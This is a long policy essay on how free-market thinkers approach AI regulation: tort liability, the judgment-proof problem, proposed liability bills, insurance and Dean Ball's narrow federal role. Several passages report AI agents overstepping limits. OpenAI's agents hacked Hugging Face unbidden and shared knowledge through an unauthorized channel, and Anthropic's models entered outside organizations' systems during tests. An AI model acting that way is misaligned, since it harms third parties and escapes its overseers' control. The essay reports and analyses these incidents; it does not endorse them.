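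A free-market reader could also object that the bill lets the White House grant waivers company by company, which invites favoritism and fails Hayek's requirement that a rule bind all producers equally. Chilson, as thezvi reports him, warned that informal government decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor insiders. The bill also has little bearing on catastrophic risk, because there are hardly any federal rules on frontier models to waive. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Cruz will then lose his chairmanship to a Democrat.

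Libertarians most strongly oppose rules that would put a government office between a company and its customers. One bill from Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit detailed information on frontier models to the Energy Department before release. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that the department could then nationalize technology it judged too dangerous, and suggests that few developers would bother to advance the frontier on those terms. Another Hawley bill would bar minors from AI companions and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Reason objects to that requirement on privacy rather than economic grounds, because it fears that verification would tie people's conversations to their identities.

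The weakest part of the free-market case may be its confidence in existing law. Trump's officials had no statute designed for dangerous models, so they based the June order on one designed for exports. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls this kind of improvisation regulatory debt, by analogy with the shortcuts that programmers take and later have to fix. The paper proposes a new expert agency with wide powers over technology companies, which R Street would strongly oppose, but its diagnosis is close to what Cato has been publishing.

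Juan Londono, a technology policy analyst at Cato, moved toward a limited statute over the autumn. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he allowed that a federal framework from Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws instead of adding to them. A few days later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he welcomed the voluntary commitment between the White House and leading AI companies as in many ways a positive step, though it left questions open. Then, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), he argued that government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which endangers constitutionally protected speech.

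He had grounds for concern. In the same month, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration's new framework for frontier models was a de facto licensing system, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered because the government had not published it.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (13 November 2026), Londono reasons that Democrats want heavy regulation but need a law that can survive Trump's veto, which leaves room for a light one. He recommends a narrow bill with a clear threshold for catastrophic risk. If the government wanted to shut a system down, it would have to defend the decision before a judge. The bill would also limit what the executive branch can do to AI companies on its own authority. A conservative who opposes every AI law, as Scalise does, would leave the executive branch's powers as they are.

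## The case for lawsuits instead of regulators

A conservative can oppose creating a new agency and still want AI companies to pay for the harm they do. Tort law already requires this of carmakers, surgeons and careless drivers. Made mostly by state judges, it lets injured people sue whoever wronged them. *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (Bolt, 2026) describes such a proposal from Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. (Judge is his first name.) Courts would apply existing tort law to AI companies after something had gone wrong, and Congress would create no new regulator.

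Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, holds a similar view. He said at a Politico event in September that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and that the task is to enforce it and adapt it to AI, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). He has more reason than most people to want harsher rules, but he also has an interest in opposing them, because they could burden Hugging Face's platform for open models.

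Lawsuits are already the country's default. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the common law of torts will largely govern frontier AI while the rules on developing and releasing models remain so thin. Anyone who blocks a federal safety law therefore ends up relying on the courts, even unintentionally.

### Negligence, defects and strict liability

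Most tort claims are for negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand gave the standard economic test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose an AI company could have removed a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million hospital outage by spending $1 million on monitoring its agents. The expected loss was $5 million, so a court applying Hand's test would find the company negligent for skipping the monitoring.

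Under product liability law, a company pays if something it sells injures someone because of a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or a missing warning. For design claims, many states require the plaintiff to identify a safer design the maker could reasonably have used, which brings the claim close to negligence. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is a product. An earlier bill from Senator Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would settle the question for AI systems by classifying them as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

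Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts mostly reserve it for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Kevin Frazier's AI Frontiers essay *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that strict liability appeals to plaintiffs because they do not have to prove a particular careless act. That matters for AI because the evidence of carelessness is usually in the developer's records. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to consider whether to run a risky experiment at all, since good precautions will not excuse it if the experiment goes wrong.

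Free-market writers favor tort law for reasons that go back to Hayek and Friedman. A court looks at one company, one model and one injury, and both sides work to find the facts because their own money is at stake. Any damages go to the victim, whereas a regulator's fine usually goes to the government. Companies can also release products without first getting permission.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, examines the historical claim behind the preference for lawsuits, that AI resembles other technologies since the First Industrial Revolution and so needs no special legal treatment. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) accepts that claim. AEI's *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes* argues that a company should not escape liability by saying "the AI did it", but should not face extra legal risk just because it used AI instead of older tools. The James Madison Institute, a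 free-market group in Florida, is more concerned about speech. Its *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* defends companies' right to design how their models respond, but accepts lawsuits for defamation.

Frazier himself thinks it may be premature to lean heavily on tort law while social norms around AI are still forming, and he fears that judges without technical expertise will steer the technology in ways they did not intend. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil objects to Frazier's support for a federal moratorium on state AI rules, which Weil thinks would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". Frazier has found a real difficulty for his own side, because the knowledge problem applies to judges as well as to agencies. But a mistaken verdict binds one defendant, and an appeal can correct it, while a mistaken federal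 rule binds the whole industry.

Dean Ball raises a more practical problem in *Where We Are Headed Part II*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He imagines a start-up that builds a sales agent on another company's frontier model and sells it to a failing business. The managers tell the agent to be more aggressive, and it defames a competitor in a small fraction of its many thousands of conversations. Everyone agrees that the competitor can sue, but a court would still have to divide the blame among the model's developer, the start-up and the managers.

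Companies will settle some of that division by contract. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the largest AI providers has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A libertarian would normally let two companies divide a risk as they please. But a defamed competitor or a hacked hospital never signed the contract, so it can still sue the provider.

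### The problem of intent

Prosecutors would have an easy case if a person had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that reports on the breach would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without permission, and Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the act as it stands.

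Lawyers disagree about how much room the act leaves. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to a clause that covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". It argues that running a model built to find software flaws, with its safeguards off and some link to the internet, could count as reckless. That seems to stretch the clause, because only the damage can be reckless and the entry must still be intentional. Mondaq cites two precedents, one involving a program that spread through university and military computers and the other a software update that Porsche sent to its customers' cars. In both, a person or company meant to reach the machines but misjudged the consequences, so neither shows that the clause covers unintended entry.

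Repeated incidents may do more to close the gap than creative readings of the law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could plausibly say it had not known they might. The same reasoning helps plaintiffs in negligence cases, because a defendant is generally liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen, and since July every frontier developer has been able to foresee that its agents might hack someone.

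Civil law can also avoid the question of intent. According to Dickinson Wright, the leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company cannot claim that its agent acted independently. This classification also makes it harder for victims to win damages. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs on the job even if the employer was careful, but the owner of a tool is normally liable only if the owner was careless or the tool was defective.

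### Hawley's liability bill

In a Washington Post article on 29 September, Hawley proposed a bill to close these gaps. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, companies would be liable for agents they design recklessly and users for agents they deploy recklessly. Prosecutors could charge a company that knows its agents are capable of crime and fails to build reasonable safeguards. Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". He argued for the idea the next day at the hearing where Ohm testified. Ohm went further and asked Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

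On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, named the bill the AI Agent Accountability Act. They may also have introduced it then by filing it, but the sources differ. Hawley's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, uses the word "announced", while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators "have introduced" it. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* uses "introduce" in the headline and "announced" in the text, and doesn't give the number that a bill receives once filed. On 9 November Dickinson Wright still described the bill as announced and not yet law. Without a confirmed filing, the senators' announcement is the best source for the bill's terms.

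MeriTalk's summary of that announcement describes a broader standard of liability than Hawley's September article, which was based on recklessness, meaning consciously ignoring a serious risk. In the summary, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do. "Reasonable" and "had reason to know" are negligence terms, so a company that honestly overlooked an obvious danger would not be liable under the September standard but could be under the October one. Conservatives who worry about vague criminal laws have grounds to object, since Murphy says the bill could send executives to prison.

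The bill would apply to any user who knowingly runs an agent "that recklessly causes" damage by hacking. If the final text attributed recklessness to the agent in this way, a court would again have to consider a machine's state of mind. The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block hacking offenses, including attempts, so it would do more than compensate for past harm. It covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

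RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) opposes the bill from the right. It argues that heavy liability would chill development during an arms race with China, and it compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. According to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, developers made a similar argument against SB 1047, an earlier California bill, when they compared their models to electrical wires and called it absurd to blame them for what users did.

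The comparison works for misuse, such as RedState's own example of hackers in China who impersonated Trump administration officials, where the criminals clearly deserve the blame. It does not work for the Hugging Face case, where no criminal was involved and a company's AI acted on its own. Even for misuse, blaming only the criminal can leave victims with nothing. LawAI, a research group on AI law, notes that the criminal may have no money, and that courts may treat the criminal's deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation back to the developer. It recommends strict liability for developers, and for some companies that deploy their models, when an attack hits critical infrastructure or involves biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

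RedState expected no such bill to pass so late in this Congress, and every unpassed bill lapses in January. The idea will probably return under other sponsors. On 7 October, Trahan, the Democrat behind the stricter draft of the FRONTIER Act, proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### When the harm exceeds what a company owns

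Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits have the advantage where companies understand their risks better than officials do, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after an injury. Rules have the advantage where the responsible company could not pay for all the harm or might never be sued.

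An AI company can escape a lawsuit if its victims don't notice the intrusion. Shortly after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests. Mondaq reports that two of the three had not noticed. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, those two would not have known they had anyone to sue.

A second Shavell article, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), is about "judgment-proof" defendants, the legal term for those who cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell showed that such a defendant also takes too little care beforehand, because it treats the harm as no larger than its own assets.

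An invented example shows the size of the effect. A company with $1 trillion to lose is running a project with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $2 billion would cut that chance to 0.01 percent.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 0.1% | 0.01% | |
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
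| Expected loss to the company | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |

Society would gain $9 billion from a precaution that costs the company $2 billion. The precaution would save the company itself only $0.9 billion, so the company skips it. This is plainly negligent under Hand's test, but knowing that a court would find it negligent does not change the company's calculation.

Those figures assume strict liability. Shavell found that a negligence rule does somewhat better, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing if disaster strikes. The precaution would then save the company its whole expected loss of $1 billion, which is still only half the cost. To find the precaution worthwhile, the company would need at least $2 trillion to lose under negligence, or about $2.2 trillion under strict liability. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing,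 which is less than either amount. Courts could collect much less than that, since the shares of a company that had just caused a catastrophe would be worth very little.

The example shows a problem with tort law only when the harm is more than the company can pay for. If the harm were $50 billion, the company would bear all of it and its incentives would match society's. Most AI accidents should be small enough for that, including any repeat of the Hugging Face breach on a similar scale. Small developers reach their limit much sooner, since a start-up with $20 million could not pay for one bad hospital outage. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role for frontier AI and says that administrative regulation is probably the better choice if only one is possible. The arithmetic supports that ranking for harms larger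 than any company could pay for.

### Insurance, punitive damages and what regulators know

Supporters of liability have proposed ways to fix it, and the most familiar is compulsory insurance. If the company in the example had to insure the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. The company would buy the precaution to save $9 billion each time, and the insurer would do the regulator's job with its own money at risk.

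But no insurance market could pay $10 trillion for a single event, and a smaller requirement does little to change the incentives of the largest companies. Ordering a company with $1 trillion to carry $100 billion of cover does not increase what it stands to lose. The requirement would mainly affect small developers, whose careless projects could do far more damage than they could pay for. Shavell warned in 2005 that such requirements can also drive out firms that ought to stay in business, which again raises the worry about capture. He added that insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, since otherwise the customer can take risks at the insurer's expense.

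Weil proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of a victim's actual losses. When an AI system causes a modest accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the catastrophe that did not happen. In the example, the company could not pay for $9 trillion of the harm, and a 0.1 percent chance of that harm is an expected loss of $9 billion. If the same carelessness also had a one-in-ten chance of causing a small accident, the punitive damages after that accident would have to be $90 billion to cover that expected loss. A company with $1 trillion could pay that and would have a strong reason to avoid it.

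An American court would be very unlikely to make such an award. Punitive damages usually require worse conduct than ordinary carelessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual losses would be constitutional. An accident that caused $50 million in losses could therefore support perhaps $450 million in punitive damages. Congress could write a different rule, but it could not override a constitutional limit by statute.

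The criminal part of the Hawley–Murphy bill addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly than its civil part does, because a prison sentence does not depend on a company's assets. An executive who could go to prison has a reason to prevent even the damage that the company could not pay for. Since the bill covers only hacking, it would create this incentive for only some catastrophes.

The best free-market reply is that regulators do not know the probabilities either. The example assumes a risk of 0.1 percent, but nobody in Washington can measure such a risk. An official would be right to order the precaution only if the true risk were at least about 0.022 percent. If the official's estimate of 0.1 percent were more than about four and a half times too high, the precaution would cost more than it was worth. Estimates of AI catastrophe differ by far more than that. Courts face the same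 problem, because a jury needs the same probability to decide whether a company was negligent. The jury would at least have the benefit of hindsight, unless the catastrophe left nobody to hold a trial.

The reply shows that a regulator can err in both directions, but the company still lacks an incentive to take the precaution, whatever the true risk turns out to be. In this example, wrongly requiring the precaution costs at most $2 billion, while wrongly omitting it costs an expected $9 billion. That supports a few cheap rules aimed at the very largest harms, but not a long list of rules, since each could waste its full cost.

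### What courts and insurers have done so far

The first important American ruling came in 2025, when a federal court in Florida allowed Megan Garcia's product liability claims against the chatbot maker Character Technologies to go ahead, according to Dickinson Wright. Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the company's role-playing chatbot, died by suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* The case shows that courts can hear claims against an AI company without a new statute. But a settlement creates no precedent, so other courts still have no final judgment on whether a chatbot is a defective product.

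Companies that use AI have had little success blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer. A federal court in California has let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells hiring software, can be liable for discrimination as an employer's agent.

Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits over OpenAI's conduct, and neither plaintiff is a company that OpenAI's agents broke into. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is fighting the case and points to its published technical report and the model it held back. Glock's proposal helps explain why the victims are absent. Tort law compensates damage, so an intrusion that causes none gives nobody a tort case. A near miss, which is the most useful warning a regulator could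 get, may therefore produce no lawsuit.

The other plaintiff is Florida, whose attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued Sam Altman personally. He has asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If he won, a judge would be running something close to a licensing scheme for a single company, without the public rulemaking required of an agency. Free-market writers who prefer courts because lawsuits don't require companies to get permission in advance would have trouble welcoming that result.

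Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026.

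A free-market reader can see the exclusions as a sign that the system is working. A business that cannot buy cover for an AI agent has a reason to think twice before using one, and specialist insurers have begun to sell the cover that others are dropping. But insurers usually exclude risks they cannot price. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent went wrong, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model.

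## The case for a small federal role limited to catastrophic risk

If insurers could not pay thousands of claims at once, victims would bear the worst AI losses themselves. For this reason, some people who dislike regulation accept a little of it. The best known is Dean Ball, who calls himself a classical liberal, meaning a libertarian who thinks the state has a few necessary jobs, such as national defense. He was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a largely hands-off program published in July 2025. He has since worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and, from July 2026, at OpenAI.

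### One exception to a general rule

Ball set out his reasoning in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in Hyperdimensional in May 2026. He calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity", which people tolerate because they cannot imagine a civilization that works without it. He therefore opposes nearly everything proposed as AI policy, including laws on algorithmic discrimination and pricing, official rules against misinformation, and pauses or bans on development. He would not tax or regulate AI to protect jobs, because he sees no problem there yet. He also dislikes the idea of juries second-guessing how a company designed its software, so he does not side with those who would rely on tort law.

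Ball's one exception is catastrophic risk, which in his May essay meant extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system. He thought AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants were already possible, and expected AI-assisted biological weapons to become a problem soon.

He gives four reasons for the exception. Mass death and destruction are bad. National defense is a main reason for having a state. Companies have too little incentive to prevent harm they could never pay for. The national-security agencies will not ignore models that can be used as weapons, whatever anyone thinks of regulation.

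The argument about incentives applies Shavell's judgment-proof problem to a real company. Ball imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion when he wrote, so a lawsuit would bankrupt it long before the victims recovered their losses. He concludes that a company has little incentive to avoid such a disaster. With $800 billion to lose, it would still find it worth spending up to 16 cents to remove each dollar of expected damage, but that incentive is much too weak.

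Ball thinks the practical reason for a small federal role may matter most. His example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over limits on how the government could use Anthropic's models, which he also discussed with Persuasion. He fears that once security officials understand what frontier AI can do, they will try to keep it for themselves. That would give government a new tool of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits. He says libertarians have mostly responded by denying the danger, which at best gains them a little time. He wants them to help define the state's role while they can still keep it small.

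### Why he doubts extinction

Ball does not expect AI to wipe out humanity. When Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, asked him why, Ball replied in the comments on his Hyperdimensional essay that researchers have made more progress on alignment than many of them expected a decade ago, though they have not solved it. He also thinks that greater intelligence brings very high but not unlimited returns in solving practical problems.

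Ball's most interesting reason for thinking that no all-knowing machine will emerge resembles Hayek's argument about central planners. Knowledge is scattered unevenly around the world, and Ball says the main obstacle to his own use of AI agents is getting them the data they need. He expects a chip manufacturer that uses agents to demand firm guarantees that its data will not reach competitors, so developers and their customers will both limit what each agent knows. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he also explained his doubts about a hostile superintelligence mainly in terms of incentives.

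Ball admits that humans are vulnerable to biological weapons, because he can imagine an AI designing one that kills everyone. This does not change his policy, which already includes strong biosecurity to guard against catastrophic risk. A legislator can therefore accept his exception without settling the argument about extinction.

The Hugging Face breach weakened the argument about limited knowledge. OpenAI's agents shared what they had learned through a channel nobody had authorized, so deliberate human effort had failed to keep their knowledge within bounds. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published on a new OpenAI blog in August, Ball (2026) cited the breach and wrote that people must also take seriously risks that do not originate with malicious humans. He still wanted collective action only for a "small but serious category of risks", in as narrow and modest a form as possible, but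 that category now included more than the human misuse he had described in May.

### Which bodies he would trust

Ball had explained in April how the government might act, just after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. His *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argued that the hands-off approach that had served the internet well was unlikely to work for models like Mythos.

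Ball rejected two stronger alternatives. A nationalized AI project might be unable to employ foreigners, who make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading companies, and taxpayers would probably balk at paying hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers. A licensing agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would have to understand every risk of a general-purpose technology while the industry and its opponents both lobbied it. Ball thinks such an agency would concentrate too much power in one office.

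Ball would start with a national transparency standard based on the California and New York laws, and funding for CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks. Private organizations would then inspect the largest developers, much as auditors do, to check whether their safeguards work as claimed. He named METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples. The inspectors could also answer specific questions from federal officials, which would give the government some of the information it wants without putting it in charge. He describes the aim with a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference".

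Ball trusts other parts of government less. According to *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he has concerns about testing by the intelligence agencies and opposes leaving decisions on frontier AI to a small group of officials.

Private inspectors would not remove the problem of trust. Sacks has already attacked METR over its connections to Anthropic, and a body that depends on the companies for access or income has reasons to avoid criticizing them. Government supervision would help, but the more closely officials supervise the inspectors, the less the inspectors protect the companies from officials.

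### The article with Ben Buchanan

On 4 May, the day before the essay appeared, Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* in The New York Times. Ball and Buchanan (2026) wrote that AI poses immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacks urgency. A licensed Arabic version in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad, *الذكاء الاصطناعي والأمن القومي الأميركي*, includes their specific proposals.

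They want Congress to require independent audits of AI developers' safety claims and practices, under government supervision. They would tighten export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and act against smuggling, because they estimate that the United States produces nearly a hundred times as much computing capacity as China. They would also cooperate with China against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They say that the federal institute for testing AI went without a director for a long time and badly needs money and experts, and that Congress has done less than the Trump administration.

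The article goes further than Ball's essay by asking federal lawmakers to protect children through age limits and parental controls, and by allowing that Congress may eventually have to deal with job losses. A day later, Ball described catastrophic risk as the one area of AI regulation he affirmatively supports. The difference may only reflect a compromise with his Democratic co-author, but it shows how quickly other exceptions can be added to a narrow one when two parties negotiate. The chip controls also depart from free-market practice and are defensible only on the ground of national defense.

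### Measuring what only the companies can see

Audits require someone outside the company who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins, thinks hardly anyone can, and she sees this as a separate reason for a government role. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she writes that outsiders rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them while those developers race to justify billions in investment. The few independent testing groups get only the access they can negotiate. When the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed in June about whether a flaw in Fable 5 was dangerous, the country had no neutral way to decide who was right.

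This argument should appeal to free-market readers more than most, because it does not depend on believing that a catastrophe is likely. People who think the companies exaggerate the danger also need a measurement to prove it. Customers and insurers cannot reward a safer model unless they can recognize one. The Constitution already gives Congress the power to fix the standard of weights and measures, so it would not be strange for Washington to provide a common standard that private laboratories apply.

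Hadfield would have the government license private verifiers to test the products themselves, which she compares to crash-testing cars. CAISI, working with other agencies and outside experts, would decide how much risk is acceptable. She prefers private verifiers to having CAISI run the tests because good tests do not exist yet, and she expects a market for verification to attract the money and talent to invent them. She devised this model with colleagues at the organization Fathom. She wrote in support of the Great American AI Act from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress closest to Ball's position.

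Hadfield admits that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. An agency that must define acceptable risk without a reliable test will be guessing. Under the bill she supports, an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous, and the judge would have to rely on that guess. Her argument is a strong case for giving outsiders access to models and funding research into testing, but for now a weaker one for letting anyone stop a release.

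Measurement also has to include models that the public never sees. In The Washington Times (2026), Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, complained in May that the White House was focusing on products about to be released and overlooking risks inside the laboratories. The Hugging Face breach began inside one of those laboratories two months later.

### Cruz and the next Congress

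Republican support for a law on catastrophic risk is growing, though much of it is still at the discussion stage. Ted Cruz, the sponsor of the SANDBOX Act, said in November that he hoped Republicans and Democrats would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. He said bipartisan conversations had already begun, according to an AP report carried by WFTV. Cruz made the remark while dismissing a proposal from John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, for a select committee on AI, which would take the subject away from existing committees such as Cruz's.

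Cruz's statement does not commit him to any bill, and he could address catastrophic risk by giving CAISI more money and requiring nothing of the companies. Still, he made it after Republicans had lost the Senate, when he could have promised only opposition. One of Hickenlooper's priorities is a strong requirement for third-party evaluation, which is close to what Ball and Buchanan proposed. Democrats alone cannot override a Trump veto, so Cruz's support would probably matter more than that of a senator who already favors regulation.

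### Whether the exception will grow

Ball's article with Buchanan angered former allies. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, denounced him on X as a turncoat and a "woke" safety advocate.

One objection is that a small federal role will not stay small. A reader of Ball's essay warned him that even a light review of models before release could become full control under a later administration. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes how that can happen without anyone intending it, as enforcement decisions become precedents that together begin to work like a rule. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* warns of permanent emergency government, in which officials would control computing and research centrally and justify this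 by the catastrophe they say they are preventing. It argues that competition, liability and reputation correct private companies, however imperfectly, while governments acting to prevent catastrophe get much weaker feedback.

Ball's own record lends the objection some support. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, supported its successor SB 53 in 2025, called for mandatory audits in May 2026, and in August added risks from AI agents acting on their own. It was reasonable for him to respond to new evidence, including more capable models and the breach. But "as narrow and modest as possible" does not specify where regulation should stop. A statute could set clearer limits with a fixed threshold and an expiry date, after which Congress would have to vote again.

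Ball replies that the state will grow anyway. The June order against Anthropic came about five weeks after his essay, and no AI law authorized it, much as he had predicted. He called the order "simply cartoonish" in a post quoted in Zvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. A narrow AI law might not have prevented it, though, because the Commerce Department would still have had its export powers. Ball's bargain protects the companies only if government also accepts limits on its own power, which Londono considers just as urgent as limits on AI.

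Another reader told Ball that nobody can eliminate catastrophic risk, because what people fear in AI is only dangerous information made slightly more accessible. The reader argued that controlling AI therefore means controlling information, and that Anthropic and its peers would become the gatekeepers. The reader also suspected that the big companies want rules in place before customers notice that open models are cheaper and good enough.

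Comparing a model to a library fits some dangers better than others. Instructions for making a pathogen are information, and a model that explains them does resemble a library. But an agent that finds a flaw in a hospital's network and breaks in is taking an action, which can't be defended as free expression. The objection to federal rules is stronger for open-weight models. If auditors check whether safeguards hold, a developer whose users can remove them will struggle to pass. An audit law would need separate terms for open models, or it could amount to a ban on them.

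Ball denies that he is secretly pursuing regulatory capture. He says he is trying to manage both the danger from AI and the security agencies' wish to control it. His new job makes that harder for critics to accept. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he would lead a team shaping the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026) announced that he would also remain a non-resident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He called for audits before the move was public, and they would apply to OpenAI itself, but what he has written since July is still the work of an interested party.

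This position also faces an objection from outside the right. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that government should make society harder to attack instead of restricting what companies sell. An attacker's success depends partly on the victim's defenses, which also work against attacks using foreign and open models. The essay blames a sclerotic federal government for neglecting this work, which makes intervention against a few AI companies look easier. Ball would agree about biosecurity. His proposed audits are compatible with better defenses, but the argument does count against giving anyone the power to block releases.

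### The Industrial Revolution answer

Compact, a political magazine, attacks from the opposite direction. Classical liberals want government to leave private industry alone because competition enriches everyone and intervention leads toward tyranny. But AI executives warn of a permanent underclass living on government payments. Compact adds that many people in the industry, influenced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, believe they are building an instrument of world government. Bostrom calls the result a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If those people are right, a government that leaves AI companies alone is helping them build the kind of government classical liberals most fear.

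Ball interests Compact because he partly admits the problem. In his essay, he is intrigued as a classical liberal by the idea that AI might one day do enough of the state's work to make new kinds of civilization possible, but as a conservative he fears that prospect because he distrusts top-down projects to remake the world.

Ball answered that he does not consider a singleton likely and that the Industrial Revolution is the best precedent. In his view, it remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted, and much of it was "done to people rather than by them", but it ended well. He said that a reasonable person of the time, perhaps including him, would not have been crazy to oppose it. He asked what a classical liberal should have thought then, and left the question open. Compact added the reply to its article and called it well put.

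The comparison is evidence against the claim that AI is a top-down project, since nobody planned the Industrial Revolution and thousands of firms took part. It is weaker if two or three companies control frontier AI and some of their leaders announce in advance that they mean to transform the world. Ball seems to have recognized this problem. In his August post, he says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy, and calls concentrated power the most serious long-run risk of AI. He imagines a state that polices its citizens with machines and draws its revenue from data centers, and so no longer needs their consent.

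Britain regulated some industry even during the Industrial Revolution. An 1833 law limited children's hours in textile mills, and Hayek later accepted rules of this kind. No single mill could have killed a million people, so the liberals of 1833 did not need the exception that Ball makes for catastrophic risk.

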